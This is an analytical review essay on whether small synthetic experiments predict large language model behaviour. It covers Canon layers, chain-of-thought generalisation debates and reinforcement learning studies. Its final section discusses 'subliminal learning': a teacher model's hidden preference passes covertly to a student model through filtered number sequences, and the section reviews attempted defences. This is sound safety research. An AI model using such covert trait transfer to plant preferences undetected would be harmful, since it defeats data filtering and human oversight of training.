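Canon raised the transformer's average by 0.8 to 1.5 points, and its score on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, by 1.3 to 2.9 points. In all four settings (three sizes, plus the runs with 2 trillion tokens), both runs with Canon beat both runs without it. If Canon made no difference and the runs were independent, that would happen about one time in 1,300. A weak baseline probably doesn't explain the gains either, because the 8-billion-parameter model without Canon scored 2.5 points above the result NVIDIA reported for a similar model trained on the same data and number of tokens.

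At 8 billion parameters, the Canon transformer matched the plain transformer's final MMLU score with 28% fewer training tokens, which Allen-Zhu rounds to about 30%. Moving the target score up or down by one point gives a saving of 26% to 34%. Training time fell by less, about 20%, because the first implementation of Canon slowed each training step by about 13%. A newer implementation slowed a 4-billion-parameter test model by only 2% to 3%.

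For the linear models, "without Canon" means with only the short convolution built into these designs. Without Canon, GDN2 scored higher than GLA5 at every size. With Canon, their averages were within 0.3 points of each other and their training losses were nearly identical. Allen-Zhu infers that GDN's more elaborate memory update may do little more than mix neighbouring tokens.

The scores at 8 billion parameters support this inference less than those at 1.3 billion. Without Canon, GDN2's lead shrank with model size, from 1.1 points to 0.7 and then 0.4, so Canon had less of a gap to close. Canon's benefit to GLA5 also shrank, from 2.8 points to 1.2 and then 0.4. Even with Canon, GDN2 kept a one-point lead on MMLU at the largest size. GLA5 also scored above Mamba2 at 3 and 8 billion parameters without Canon layers, so its lead at those sizes does not depend on them.

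### What the small tasks had predicted

Part 4.1 appeared on 2 May 2025 with results for transformers, GLA and Mamba2. The large transformers became public on 23 July 2025, so the prediction that Canon would improve them was public before the results, although these dates do not show when the large runs began.

The order is less clear for GDN. Allen-Zhu added it to Part 4.1 in a later, undated version, and released the large linear-model results on 9 December 2025. The current text of Part 4.1 already mentions the large runs. The full account of those runs, Part 4.2, followed in November 2026. It includes a list of the findings from the small tasks and what became of them. The last row below is a further claim from Part 4.1 that the list leaves out:

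| Finding on the small tasks | Large runs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Canon improves transformers | Higher average in all eight matched pairs | Confirmed |
| With Canon, using less position encoding helps on inputs longer than those in training | Better on longer inputs, but both changes came together | Confirmed only for the combination |
| Canon helps GLA most, then GDN, then Mamba2 | Benchmark gains followed this order at two of three sizes | Mostly confirmed |
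| With Canon, GLA matches GDN and beats Mamba2 | True of the benchmark average at every size | Confirmed |
| Linear models are poor at retrieving facts from their input | Clear gap with 500 tokens of unrelated text | Confirmed |
| Linear models learn multi-step reasoning more slowly | Nearly every model close to chance | Untested |
| A smaller output gate improves GLA and GDN | Comparison made in separate runs, without published results | Cannot be checked |
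| Canon never hurts | Mamba2's MMLU score fell from 45.4% to 43.1% at 1.3 billion | Failed |

Other results at full scale had not been predicted. The small tasks gave no figure for the token saving, and Allen-Zhu had expected an 8-billion-parameter model to answer simple two-step questions. All the predictions were about directions and rankings, not amounts.

Two of the confirmed rankings were also less definite beforehand than the list suggests. The text of Part 4.1 describes GDN, not Mamba2, as the design that benefits least from Canon, calling the improvement marginal for GDN and notable on two tasks for Mamba2. And with Canon, GLA clearly beat Mamba2 on only one of the five tasks, Brevo, and lost to it on Mano. Standard benchmarks mostly test knowledge, and GLA had only matched Mamba2 or fallen behind it on the small knowledge tasks. Predicting a single average from five rankings would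 have required a rule for combining them, which Part 4.1 does not provide.

A clearer test of the prediction about retrieval used prompts that give the birth years of five people, mixed with unrelated Wikipedia text, and ask for the first person's year. Without the extra text, every model scored at least 99%. With 500 tokens of it, the transformers stayed above 99%, while the linear models scored between 72% and 98%. With 2,000 tokens, the best linear model at 8 billion parameters scored 68%, and both transformers scored more than 97%.

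This gap is large but does not show up at all in the benchmark averages. At 8 billion parameters, every linear model had lower perplexity on Wikipedia text than the plain transformer, so a method that predicts only loss, like that of Poli and colleagues, would miss the gap. But it was also the safest prediction on the list, because Arora and colleagues had reported poor recall in attention-free models in 2023, and Allen-Zhu had already seen the gap on this same test in the 1.3-billion-parameter models.

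Five names and years would easily fit into a linear model's memory, so Allen-Zhu suspects that these models are slow to learn what to keep, because the question comes only at the end. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) found a similar pattern on MQAR. Versions of linear attention with gates that let old contents fade learned more slowly than ungated versions, but gradually approached their performance.

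### When every model is guessing

On the small tasks, transformers and linear models differed most in following chains, where transformers managed two to four times as many steps. To look for this difference in the large models, Allen-Zhu used a two-step version of the birth-year test. The prompt gives the birth years of three people, then pairs each of them with a new person born in the same year. The model must immediately give the birth year of one of the new people, which requires finding the matching person and then that person's year.

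Picking one of the three years at random gives 33.3% accuracy. Without extra text, every model scored within 5 points of this except the 8-billion-parameter transformers, which reached about 50%. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of their advantage.

This is a floor effect, a failure to see differences because every model scores near chance. Suppose that one design has learned to solve 2% of the questions, another has learned to solve 6%, and both guess on the rest. Their expected scores are

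$$0.02 + \frac{0.98}{3} = 34.7\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.06 + \frac{0.94}{3} = 37.3\%$$

The second design is three times as good, but the scores differ by only 2.7 points. Allen-Zhu used 1,000 questions at each length, so the standard error of the difference between two models is about 2.1 points. A test of this size would often miss the difference, even without random variation between training runs.

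Tests that are too easy hide differences between models in the same way. On a popular retrieval test in which the model must find a "special magic number" in a long text, all the large models scored above 99% at 500 tokens. The sentence containing the number stands out from the surrounding text, unlike a birth year.

Allen-Zhu concludes that small synthetic tasks can be better than real training for telling designs apart. Part of this is well supported. Equal scores near chance are no evidence that two designs are equally good, and the transformer's gain from Canon wasn't visible after 100 billion tokens but appeared after a trillion. Allen-Zhu can't say whether the additional tokens or the better dataset caused this. A synthetic run is also 100 to 1,000 times cheaper, so researchers can repeat it.

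But a difference found on synthetic data may not exist in models trained on real text. Depo contains many examples at every chain length. Web text has far fewer, and a design that learns fastest from many examples may have no advantage when they are rare. The largest transformers' 50% score fits the synthetic ranking, since no linear model did as well, but it is only weak evidence because it comes from one model size and the effect mostly disappears with longer prompts. The ranking on multi-step reasoning has therefore not been properly tested at scale.

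If researchers count every gain as confirmation and dismiss every null result as a test that was too weak, no result can count against the synthetic ranking. To avoid this, they can decide in advance what size of effect a test could detect. They could also raise scores that are near the minimum by adding simple two-step examples to the pretraining data early on, as Allen-Zhu recommends. Adding equal amounts for each design would show whether transformers learn the skill faster when most of the data is ordinary text.

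### Other explanations and outside checks

The large transformer runs do not isolate the effect of Canon layers, because the models with Canon layers also used a different position encoding. Transformers usually encode each token's position by rotating parts of its internal numbers. The plain models applied this to all the numbers in each attention head, and the Canon models to only a quarter of them. On the small tasks, Part 4.1 had found that Canon layers help even with the full encoding, and that reducing the encoding helps further. The encoding may matter a great deal on some long inputs. With 4,000 tokens of unrelated text, the two changes together raised the 1.3-billion-parameter transformer's score on the one-step birth-year test from 40% to 93%, and many of those prompts would have been slightly longer than anything in training.

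The linear models give cleaner evidence because they had no explicit position encoding to change. GLA5 and GDN2 both improved at every size, so Canon layers do help on real text. But at 8 billion parameters, their averages rose by only 0.4 and 0.2 points over baselines that already had a convolution.

Allen-Zhu varied the learning rate instead of repeating runs with new random seeds. This is enough to support the transformer result, where every comparison went the same way. It is weaker support for rankings that depend on a few tenths of a point, especially since the published averages use the best learning rate for each benchmark separately. The linear models at 1.3 and 3 billion parameters were also trained with three learning rates, against two for the transformers, and for two to three times as many steps on the same number of tokens. These advantages strengthen the evidence that the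 linear models are poor at retrieval, but make their lead on the benchmark averages less convincing.

The same person invented Canon layers, designed the synthetic tasks, made the predictions and ran the tests, and there is still little independent evidence. Forgather's *Canon Layer Experiments*, from an outside software project, compares Canon layers in different positions, with and without position encoding, but its models have 4 million parameters, too few to test whether the gains hold in larger models. Allen-Zhu notes that two much larger open models, Inkling and Marin 535B-A23B, have added short convolutions since Part 4.1 appeared. Their developers evidently thought the convolutions were worth including, but adoption alone doesn't show how the models would perform without them.

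Other researchers can check much of the work. The training recipes, scores and curves for all 64 runs are public, as are the weights of the 16 transformers, but not those of the linear models. Repeating one of the 1.3-billion-parameter runs with a new seed would take about 7,000 GPU-hours, roughly a sixth of what an 8-billion-parameter run takes.

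## Disputed conclusions about step-by-step reasoning

Allen-Zhu used generated tasks to predict which model designs would do best. Other researchers have used such tasks to draw much broader conclusions about chain-of-thought, the intermediate steps that a language model writes before its answer. One group concluded that models can learn to plan a solution much as people do, and another that models' reasoning is a "brittle mirage". In both cases, critics mostly accepted the measurements but argued that they showed little about large language models.

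### School arithmetic from a graph

In Part 2.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model that solves school maths problems has learned to reason or has memorised solution templates. To rule out test problems leaking into the training data, they trained GPT-2-type models only on iGSM, a dataset they generated.

The generator starts from a hierarchy, such as schools that contain classrooms that contain backpacks. It then draws a dependency graph, in which an arrow from one quantity to another means that the second depends on the first. It writes sentences that define the quantities, shuffles them and asks a question. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so only the remainder after division by 23 counts. One of the easier problems asks how many backpacks Central High has:

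| Quantity | Calculation | Value modulo 23 |
|---|---|---|
| School daypacks in each dance studio | Given | 17 |
| Messenger backpacks in each film studio | Given | 13 |
| Film studios at Central High | 17 + 13 = 30 | 7 |
| School daypacks in each film studio | 12 + 13 + 7 = 32 | 9 |
| All backpacks in each film studio | 9 + 13 = 22 | 22 |
| All backpacks at Central High | 7 × 22 = 154 | 16 |

No sentence in the problem defines either of the last two quantities. The model has to learn that school daypacks and messenger backpacks are both backpacks, and that it must multiply the number in each studio by the number of studios. The problem also describes classrooms at another school, which the solution leaves out because the answer doesn't depend on them.

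In the harder of two datasets, training problems needed up to 21 operations and test problems up to 32. The training and test problems shared no solution templates, and a program checked every step. A 12-layer model solved over 99% of new problems with up to 21 operations, 96.0% of those with 28 and 84.3% of those with 32. On these problems, it almost never calculated an unnecessary quantity.

To find out how the model did this, Ye and colleagues trained small classifiers on its internal activity, a method called probing. Before the model wrote its first step, one classifier could predict which quantities the answer required, with 99.6% accuracy for problems with 21 operations and 95.5% for those with 32. Another could predict which quantities depended on which, even when this was irrelevant to the question. Ye and colleagues called this the first evidence that a language model can learn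 useful skills beyond those it needs to fit its training data.

The classifiers also helped trace mistakes. When the researchers changed the question in a finished problem, the model sometimes calculated unnecessary quantities. On the harder dataset, the classifier had marked 76% to 83% of these as necessary, so the error was usually present before the model wrote the step. Depth also affected accuracy. A 20-layer model solved 87.4% of the problems with 32 operations, while a four-layer model with about twice as many weights solved 27.3%.

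In a one-page conference summary, the team wrote that models plan their solutions "like Humans" and that the depth result refutes OpenAI's scaling law. In the paper, they are more cautious about models such as GPT-4. Their evidence is that GPT-4 and GPT-4o made two of the same kinds of mistake, calculating unnecessary quantities and trying to calculate quantities before they had the inputs. Almost any solver would sometimes make these mistakes, so the resemblance is weak evidence of a shared mechanism.

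### Davis's objections

Davis (2024), in *An Ill-Designed Study of Math Word Problems in Large Language Models*, first objected to the text of the problems. A typical sentence begins "The number of each Film Studio's School Daypack equals", which Davis calls gibberish, and every sentence follows much the same pattern. Ye and colleagues had described the data as highly diverse, with at least 7 billion solution templates for problems with 15 operations. Davis replied that 7 billion is small for combinations of 15 elements. It amounts to about 4.5 options per operation (Davis's own figure is 3.9), whereas English has more than 10<sup>50</sup> meaningful 15-word sentences.

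One side counts templates and the other counts possible sentences. A network with about 100 million weights could not have memorised all 7 billion templates. But the number of possible sentences matters for whether the results apply to ordinary word problems, and Davis is right that the dataset is extremely uniform.

Davis also objected to arithmetic modulo 23, under which seven children who each have 20 cookies have two in total. In the 2025 conference version, Ye and colleagues say they wanted to separate reasoning from arithmetic, so that a multiplication slip would not cause a wrong answer, and that their conclusions would hold with a larger modulus, such as 2003. The aim is reasonable, but Davis had already described a more natural way to achieve it by choosing small, plausible values first and then writing relations that fit them.

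The problems also require almost no common sense. A reader solving a standard problem about a farmer who sells milk has to know that the farmer ends up with less milk and more money. Ye and colleagues deliberately left out such knowledge, so their results can't show how a model combines it with calculation.

Davis was also unimpressed by the network's success on longer problems, because they contain the same types of sentence as the training problems, only more of them. Davis does not consider the network a language model, since it learned only arithmetic relations in a vocabulary of a few hundred words, but accepts that a large language model might be able to do anything this network can.

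Davis accepts only one result without reservation, that the model writes the shortest solution, and finds it rather interesting. Davis thinks the main probing result simply follows from it, because a model could not reliably avoid unnecessary steps without first working out the whole solution. That goes slightly too far, because at each step the model needs to identify only one quantity that is both necessary and ready to calculate. The finding that it has identified all the necessary quantities at the start therefore adds information beyond the shortest-solution result.

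Davis's objection to the claim about extra skills is stronger. Training rewards the model for predicting the next token, and if the question comes last, working out all the dependencies in advance helps it predict the first step. But Ye and colleagues also trained models on problems that began with the question. Those models could have ignored the irrelevant dependencies, yet the classifiers still identified those dependencies with about 98% accuracy or better. The skill may be a by-product of reading the problem efficiently, but the task doesn't obviously require it.

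Davis expected the defence that an idealised experiment doesn't have to be realistic, and answered that the researchers should then have used plain equations and described the work as a study of equations. That defence is still the best reply to his criticism, and it protects the narrower conclusions. The experiment establishes that a transformer can learn to plan a solution from examples of finished solutions, and the strange English doesn't change that. It doesn't establish that models trained on real text plan in the same way. It also didn't test people, so it doesn't establish that models plan like them.

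Ye and colleagues note a further limit to the depth result. If the training solutions spelled out the planning, the model would no longer need so many layers to plan without writing it out. Current reasoning models write at length about what to try next, so the result may not apply to them.

### Two operations on four letters

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, drew a far more pessimistic conclusion from a simpler generator with two operations. Rotation replaces each letter with the one 13 places further on in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. A shift moves the first letter to the end, so NCCYR becomes CCYRN. Each training example gives a string and two operations, followed by the intermediate string and the answer. The experiments mostly used four-letter strings, of which there are 456,976, and a four-layer transformer that represented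 each token with only 32 numbers.

| Combinations in training | Combination tested | Intermediate step right | Answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate, rotate | Rotate, rotate | 100% | 100% |
| The other three | Rotate, rotate | 100% | 0.01% |
| Rotate, shift | Shift, rotate | 0% | 100% |

In the second row, the model had been trained on both operations but never on two rotations in a row. It wrote the correct intermediate string and then finished as if the second operation were a shift. A model that always did this would happen to be right on only 26 of the 456,976 strings, such as ANAN. That is 0.006%, which rounds to the reported score. In the third row, the model applied the operations in the order it had seen in training, and its answer was still right because the order of these two operations doesn't affect the result.

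Zhao and colleagues concluded that chain-of-thought reasoning reproduces patterns from the training data and fails on problems that differ even moderately from those patterns. They also found that the model failed on strings of three or five letters and on problems with one or three operations.

The training data could also explain the result. Because one of the four combinations was left out, an opening rotation was always followed by a shift, and the model could work out the answer in those cases without using the second instruction. The experiment therefore can't distinguish a model that can't combine familiar operations from one that never had to read the second instruction. A later version of the paper added a third operation, which reverses the string, but its tests still used two operations at a time and left out one combination, so the same shortcut was available. In those tests,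 the models got 7% to 9% of the full solutions right.

The evidence that models fail on new lengths has a similar weakness, because every training string had four letters and every training problem had two operations. When Zhao and colleagues packed the training text so that the model saw varied lengths, it did better on new ones. The iGSM models saw many different lengths in training and could solve problems 50% longer than those they had trained on. Davis may have dismissed that result too quickly, since models evidently do not extend to longer problems automatically.

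Fine-tuning quickly fixed the failures on new operations. It generally needed only about 0.015% new data, which is about 70 strings if the percentage is of the full set. Zhao and colleagues describe such fine-tuning as a patch that slightly widens the range of data the model can handle. But a model that learns from 70 strings and then handles hundreds of thousands of others has learned a procedure for that combination of operations rather than memorised the answers, probably by reusing parts of what it already knew.

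### Larger models and a theorem

In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, Goedecke made four objections to the original study. The task is computation rather than reasoning, because it has only one path to follow, whereas a reasoning model considers several and often changes course with words like "wait". The network has about 600,000 parameters, which is too small to tell us much about models large enough to reason. The study doesn't compare the model with people, who also reason badly outside their field. It also never defines the "real" reasoning that the model supposedly lacks.

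In the later version, Zhao and colleagues partly addressed the point about size by repeating the tests with two larger pretrained models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B-Instruct, after fine-tuning them on the letter tasks. Both scored 100% on familiar combinations. On new combinations of familiar operations, LLaMA scored 8.52% and Qwen 0.01%, and both scored zero or almost zero when at least one operation was new.

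However, both models also scored zero on problems with a single operation. They must have been able to do one step, because they correctly carried out both operations in the two-step problems. Fine-tuning on one rigid format had probably taught them always to produce two steps. These results show that narrow fine-tuning can make a large model inflexible, but they don't measure how the same model reasons without it.

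The synthetic data does omit examples of changing course, but a generator can include them. In Part 2.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, Ye and colleagues added errors followed immediately by corrections to the iGSM solutions used in pretraining, and accuracy rose from 78% to 94%. Goedecke's demand for a human comparison matters less. It is relevant to whether "mirage" is a fair word, but Zhao's more specific prediction, that accuracy falls as test problems become less like the training data, could be true regardless of how people perform.

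Zhao and colleagues support that prediction with a theorem. In the later version it is

$$R_{\text{test}} \le \hat R_{\text{train}} + 2B\,\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here *R*<sub>test</sub> is the expected loss on test problems, *R̂*<sub>train</sub> is the average loss on the *n* training examples, *B* is the largest possible loss, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. Δ is the total variation distance between the training and test data, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap.

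This is an upper bound on how badly a model can do, so it can't imply that a model will do badly. A program that always applies the two operations correctly makes no errors on any combination, and it satisfies the inequality however large Δ is. The bound is also uninformative in the cases that Zhao and colleagues emphasise. If loss is the error rate, *B* is 1. When the tested combination never occurs in training, Δ is also 1, so the theorem guarantees only that the error rate is no higher than 200%.

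A second theorem does state that accuracy falls exponentially once a problem is novel enough, but only because its proof makes the very similar assumption that every new letter, operation or combination multiplies the chance of success by a factor below one. The theorem's "failure threshold" is the logarithm of the success rate on familiar problems, divided by a positive constant. That logarithm is never above zero, so the threshold isn't either, and any novelty exceeds it.

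Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can fully estimate the distance Δ for commercial models, whose training data are secret. Publishing the data would not entirely solve this, because the distance also depends on which problems researchers count as the same. Nearly every new prompt lies outside the training data if the wording must be identical, but even two rotations in a row lie inside it if problems only need to share the same basic operations. Unless researchers choose a criterion before the test, they can explain any success by calling the problem familiar and any failure by calling it novel. The final abstract, published in *Findings of ACL 2026*, still uses the phrase "brittle mirage".

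### A rule with one case missing

In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Gray (2026) built a test in which copying the most similar training examples gives the wrong answer. The data come from a cellular automaton, a row of cells that are each 0 or 1 and all update together. A cell becomes 1 if it and its two neighbours contain an odd number of ones, and otherwise becomes 0. Three cells can form eight patterns, so the rule has eight cases. Gray hid one case by never grading the model's predictions where its pattern occurred.

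Suppose the hidden pattern is 111, for which the right answer is 1. The three most similar patterns (110, 101 and 011) all give 0. Of the seven visible patterns, four give 0 and three give 1. Gray proved that several standard similarity-based methods must get the hidden case wrong.

A two-layer transformer could still learn the hidden case from indirect evidence. The model predicted four updates in a row. Hidden positions were not graded in training, but a wrong value in one caused errors in later updates at positions that were. After 50 passes through the data, 8 of 80 runs had recovered the hidden case. With 220 passes, 47 of 60 runs recovered it on the patterns that had failed at first. In two models that scored 100%, Gray fitted a formula to the network's computation and found that it matched the rule.

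"Never seen" therefore means that the model never saw the answer directly, although the data determined it. Unlike in normal language model training, the model's probabilities for one update became its input for the next, so that the error signal could pass back through all four updates. In tests with a related rule, only one of ten runs succeeded when these probabilities were rounded to 0 or 1, and predicting a single update never worked.

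Gray's other experiment used ordinary next-token training and is closer to Zhao's. The model received five numbers, inferred from four of them which two operations connected those four, and applied the operations in a written calculation. The seven operations made 49 ordered pairs, and training included all but one. Gray examined four choices of the missing pair in detail, and average accuracy on the missing pair ranged from 28% to 73%. It fell to between 6% and 33% when Gray removed the intermediate steps.

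In Gray's experiment, written steps helped a model with a combination it had not been trained on. The network had about 180,000 parameters, fewer than Zhao's, so small size can't be the whole reason for Zhao's result. A likelier reason is the variety of combinations in training. Each of Gray's operations appeared alongside at least six others, so ignoring either operation in a pair would have caused errors in training. The experiments of Ramesh and colleagues on chains of functions also suggest that variety matters, since training on a small share of the possible chains was enough for a model to handle many new ones. But the tasks differ in other ways too, and nobody has yet varied only the number of operations in Zhao's setup.

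Gray presents the result as a proof of possibility. It refutes the claim that transformers can only interpolate between similar examples, but it doesn't show how often large language models do more than interpolate. Many runs failed even in Gray's small setting.

### What reinforcement learning adds

Zhao's small models learned only by predicting the next token. Developers of reasoning models add reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this teaches new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. It is hard to answer this question by studying a commercial model, because nobody outside the company knows what the model could do before reinforcement learning.

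Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, controlled every stage of training. Like Ye and colleagues, they turned dependency graphs into word problems. They pretrained a 100-million-parameter model on problems with 2 to 10 operations, then applied reinforcement learning with problems of different lengths. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was right. Their main measure was pass@128, the share of problems the model solves at least once in 128 attempts. If reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable, accuracy on the first attempt should improve but pass@128 should not.

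That happened on problems with 2 to 10 operations. On longer problems, pass@128 rose by up to 42%, but the gains were consistent only when the reinforcement learning used problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could already solve occasionally. Problems with 17 to 20 operations were too hard to learn from, presumably because the model produced almost no correct attempts to reward.

They also tested transfer to a new setting, such as from problems about animals in a zoo to problems about teachers in a school. When problems in the new setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning failed to extend the model's skills to that setting. When they made up 1%, all of them two-operation problems, the model learned to solve problems with up to 20 operations. In another experiment, they split a fixed computing budget between reinforcement learning and an extra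 stage of ordinary training on problems with 11 to 14 operations. On the hardest problems, the combination beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8%.

These results agree with part of Zhao's account, since what the model can learn later depends heavily on its earlier training data. But they contradict the idea that step-by-step reasoning stops working outside those data. The pretrained model could sometimes solve problems longer than any in its pretraining data, and reinforcement learning strengthened this ability.

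Zhang and colleagues use the results to explain why, in larger models, some researchers had found no gain in pass@128 on standard maths and coding problems, which pretraining covers well, while others had found large gains on unfamiliar puzzles. The explanation is plausible, but those findings came before it, so they don't test it. The 1% figure, like the earlier threshold for the number of training tasks, can't carry over to a web corpus.

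The advice to train on problems that a model fails at first but solves within many attempts is easier to test, because developers can measure this for any model without knowing its training data. Measuring Zhao's distance requires knowing that data. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) has since used the same kind of generated problems to test a theory of when rewarding only final answers teaches a model to reason. It treats models pretrained on those problems separately from models with real-world pretraining, so a prediction can be checked in both.

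### Proofs of open problems

By late 2026, reasoning models had helped to solve mathematical problems that had been open for decades, with proofs written so that a computer could check every step. The models can't have copied these proofs from their training text, because nobody had found them before. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that chain-of-thought reasoning is a mirage. If "beyond the training distribution" includes problems that nobody had solved, chain-of-thought doesn't always fail there.

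Zhao and colleagues treated the failure of their study's small models on a new arrangement of familiar steps as the central evidence for their view. A defender of that view could reply that each step of these proofs resembled something in the training data and only the arrangement was new. But if new arrangements count as familiar, we could no longer use their prediction to tell when a model will fail.

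The proofs are less informative about how reliable any one chain of reasoning is, because a system with a proof checker can discard any number of bad attempts and keep a good one. A model may therefore do well even if most of its attempts fail.

Making small changes to ordinary problems tests Zhao's view more directly. Zhao and colleagues cite *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), in which Mirzadeh and colleagues found that adding irrelevant clauses to problems sharply reduced models' performance. But the models they tested are now old, so the study doesn't show how current models would perform.

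The proofs also do not confirm the claim that models plan like people. Ye and colleagues identified planning by examining the internal activity of small networks, and a correct proof does not reveal the internal activity of the model that wrote it. To test their account on a current model, researchers could give an open-weight model ordinary word problems with irrelevant facts and check whether, before it writes anything, its internal activity distinguishes the quantities needed for the solution from the irrelevant ones.

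## Predicting how traits and knowledge pass from training data to a model

AI safety researchers often want to predict what a model tends to do rather than how well it scores. A model may have picked up a preference from data that never mention it, or may still hold knowledge it no longer shows. Researchers have studied such cases with very small networks and invented facts. The strength of the evidence from these experiments depends partly on whether they came before or after the corresponding finding in large models.

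### A preference hidden in numbers

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a language model (the teacher) in its instructions that it loved owls, then had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discarded every completion that contained anything but numbers and fine-tuned a second copy of the model (the student) on the rest, without the instructions. The student came to prefer owls too. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), Li, Ying and colleagues repeated the experiment with cats and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The original model named the cat as its favourite animal in 3.1% of answers, compared with 2.9% for a student of an ordinary teacher and 91.1% for a student of the cat-loving teacher.

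Cloud's team then looked for the same effect in a much simpler network that recognises handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The network has ten outputs for the ten digits and three extra outputs that don't correspond to anything. The teacher learns to classify digits using only the ten digit outputs. The student starts from the same initial weights as the teacher and learns to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise, so it is never trained on digits. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, ran this experiment 100 times. On average, the students classified 55% of real digits correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing. Individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%.

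### The theorem

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains why this can happen. Teacher and student start from the same weights θ<sub>0</sub>, and the teacher takes one small gradient step on its own loss *L<sub>T</sub>*:

$$\theta_T = \theta_0 + \varepsilon d, \qquad d = -\nabla L_T(\theta_0)$$

Now the student tries to match the teacher's outputs on some input, which can be anything. Let *J* be the matrix of derivatives of those outputs with respect to the weights. Because the step was small, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about ε*Jd*. With squared error, the student's gradient step is therefore in the direction

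$$s = J^{\top}(\varepsilon J d), \qquad\text{so}\qquad d \cdot s = \varepsilon\,\lVert Jd\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student never moves against the direction the teacher took. Unless the dot product of their updates is exactly zero, a small enough step lowers the teacher's loss *L<sub>T</sub>*, even though the student has no access to the data used to compute that loss.

The proof assumes that the teacher and student start with the same weights. If they don't, their outputs differ for reasons unrelated to the teacher's training, and training the student to match the teacher's outputs could move its weights in any direction. The proof also assumes small training steps, and it gives the direction of the student's change but not its size. Strictly, it doesn't cover the owl experiment, because the teacher was only given instructions, so its weights were the same as the student's starting weights.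 It comes closer to covering a variant in which Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned the teacher to prefer owls.

Real training takes thousands of steps, so Kitkana and Arora checked whether the alignment lasts. In the digit experiment, the student's gradient pointed at least slightly towards better digit classification on 78% of steps. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was only 0.0075. When they removed the helpful part of each step, accuracy fell to 10%, though the student matched the extra outputs as well as before. They left harmful steps unchanged, which makes low accuracy more likely, but the result still suggests that the student learns to classify digits through a tiny, steady bias in its gradients.

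They also tried a defence called liminal training, which keeps the student's outputs close to the original model's early in training. It had reduced the transfer in small language models, but on digits the students still reached 49%, so results from the digit network poorly predicted how well this defence worked in those language models.

### Explaining a result that is already known

According to *Omniscaling to MNIST*, an essay by a member of the team, the language-model results surprised the researchers so much that they turned to digits to test whether the effect was a general property of neural networks or a quirk of their setup. Their first digit experiment passed on a bias towards answering "0". When that worked, they replaced it with the more impressive version.

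Working in this order is legitimate, but it makes the match weaker evidence for the explanation, because researchers who already know the result have more freedom to find an experiment that reproduces it. Suppose a correct theory has a 90% chance of producing a match and a wrong one has a 30% chance. One match in a test fixed beforehand triples the odds in favour of the theory. If researchers can try five small experiments and keep whichever matches, a wrong theory will produce at least one match 83% of the time, and the odds rise by a factor of only 1.2. Nobody has suggested that Cloud's team did this.

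The theorem is more useful for making predictions. It suggests that the effect should fail, or at least weaken, when the teacher and student come from different base models. It also applies to anything the teacher learned, so complicated skills should pass to the student along with preferences.

### Different base models

Cloud and colleagues found that a preference passed between copies of the same model but not, for example, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. This result agrees with the theorem, but the two appeared in the same paper, so we can't tell from publication dates whether the prediction came first. The theorem proves that a shared starting point is enough for transfer, but not that transfer fails without one.

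In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested the prediction after it was public. They used small Pythia and OLMo models, whose initial random weights and pretraining data they could vary separately. They trained thousands of students on numbers and counted how many gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student did. Chance alone would rarely have put more than about 6% of students in that group.

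| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same initial weights, different corpus | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo, different initial weights, same corpus | 48% | 3.4 |
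| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Only the same-model rows satisfy the theorem, because its condition applies to the weights at the start of fine-tuning, and pretraining has made those weights differ in the other pairs. The effect was much weaker in every other row, as one forecast predicted, but the forecast of no effect failed. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argued that the models must share a starting point because only nearly identical networks link a bias to the same changes in their output. That claim now looks too strong, although the largest cross-model gains in Pythia often came after training so long that it damaged the students' general language ability.

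Tang and colleagues found that transfer was more consistent, and took less training, when the student learned from the teacher's full probabilities instead of sampled numbers. This way, a preference for bears passed between models in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. This is less surprising, because the probabilities include those for animal names. When they left these names out of the loss for one of these pairs, almost nothing passed from the smaller Pythia model to the larger one. Preferences have also passed between model families through ordinary written answers, but Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) report in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that such answers keep subtle traces of the preference, which human readers can often spot.

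In *Learning Through Noise*, Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) later used the digit network to test more precisely what a student must share with its teacher. They gave students new random weights in different parts of the network. Students with new hidden layers could still learn to classify digits if there were enough extra outputs to match, but those with a new output layer for the digits stayed at chance.

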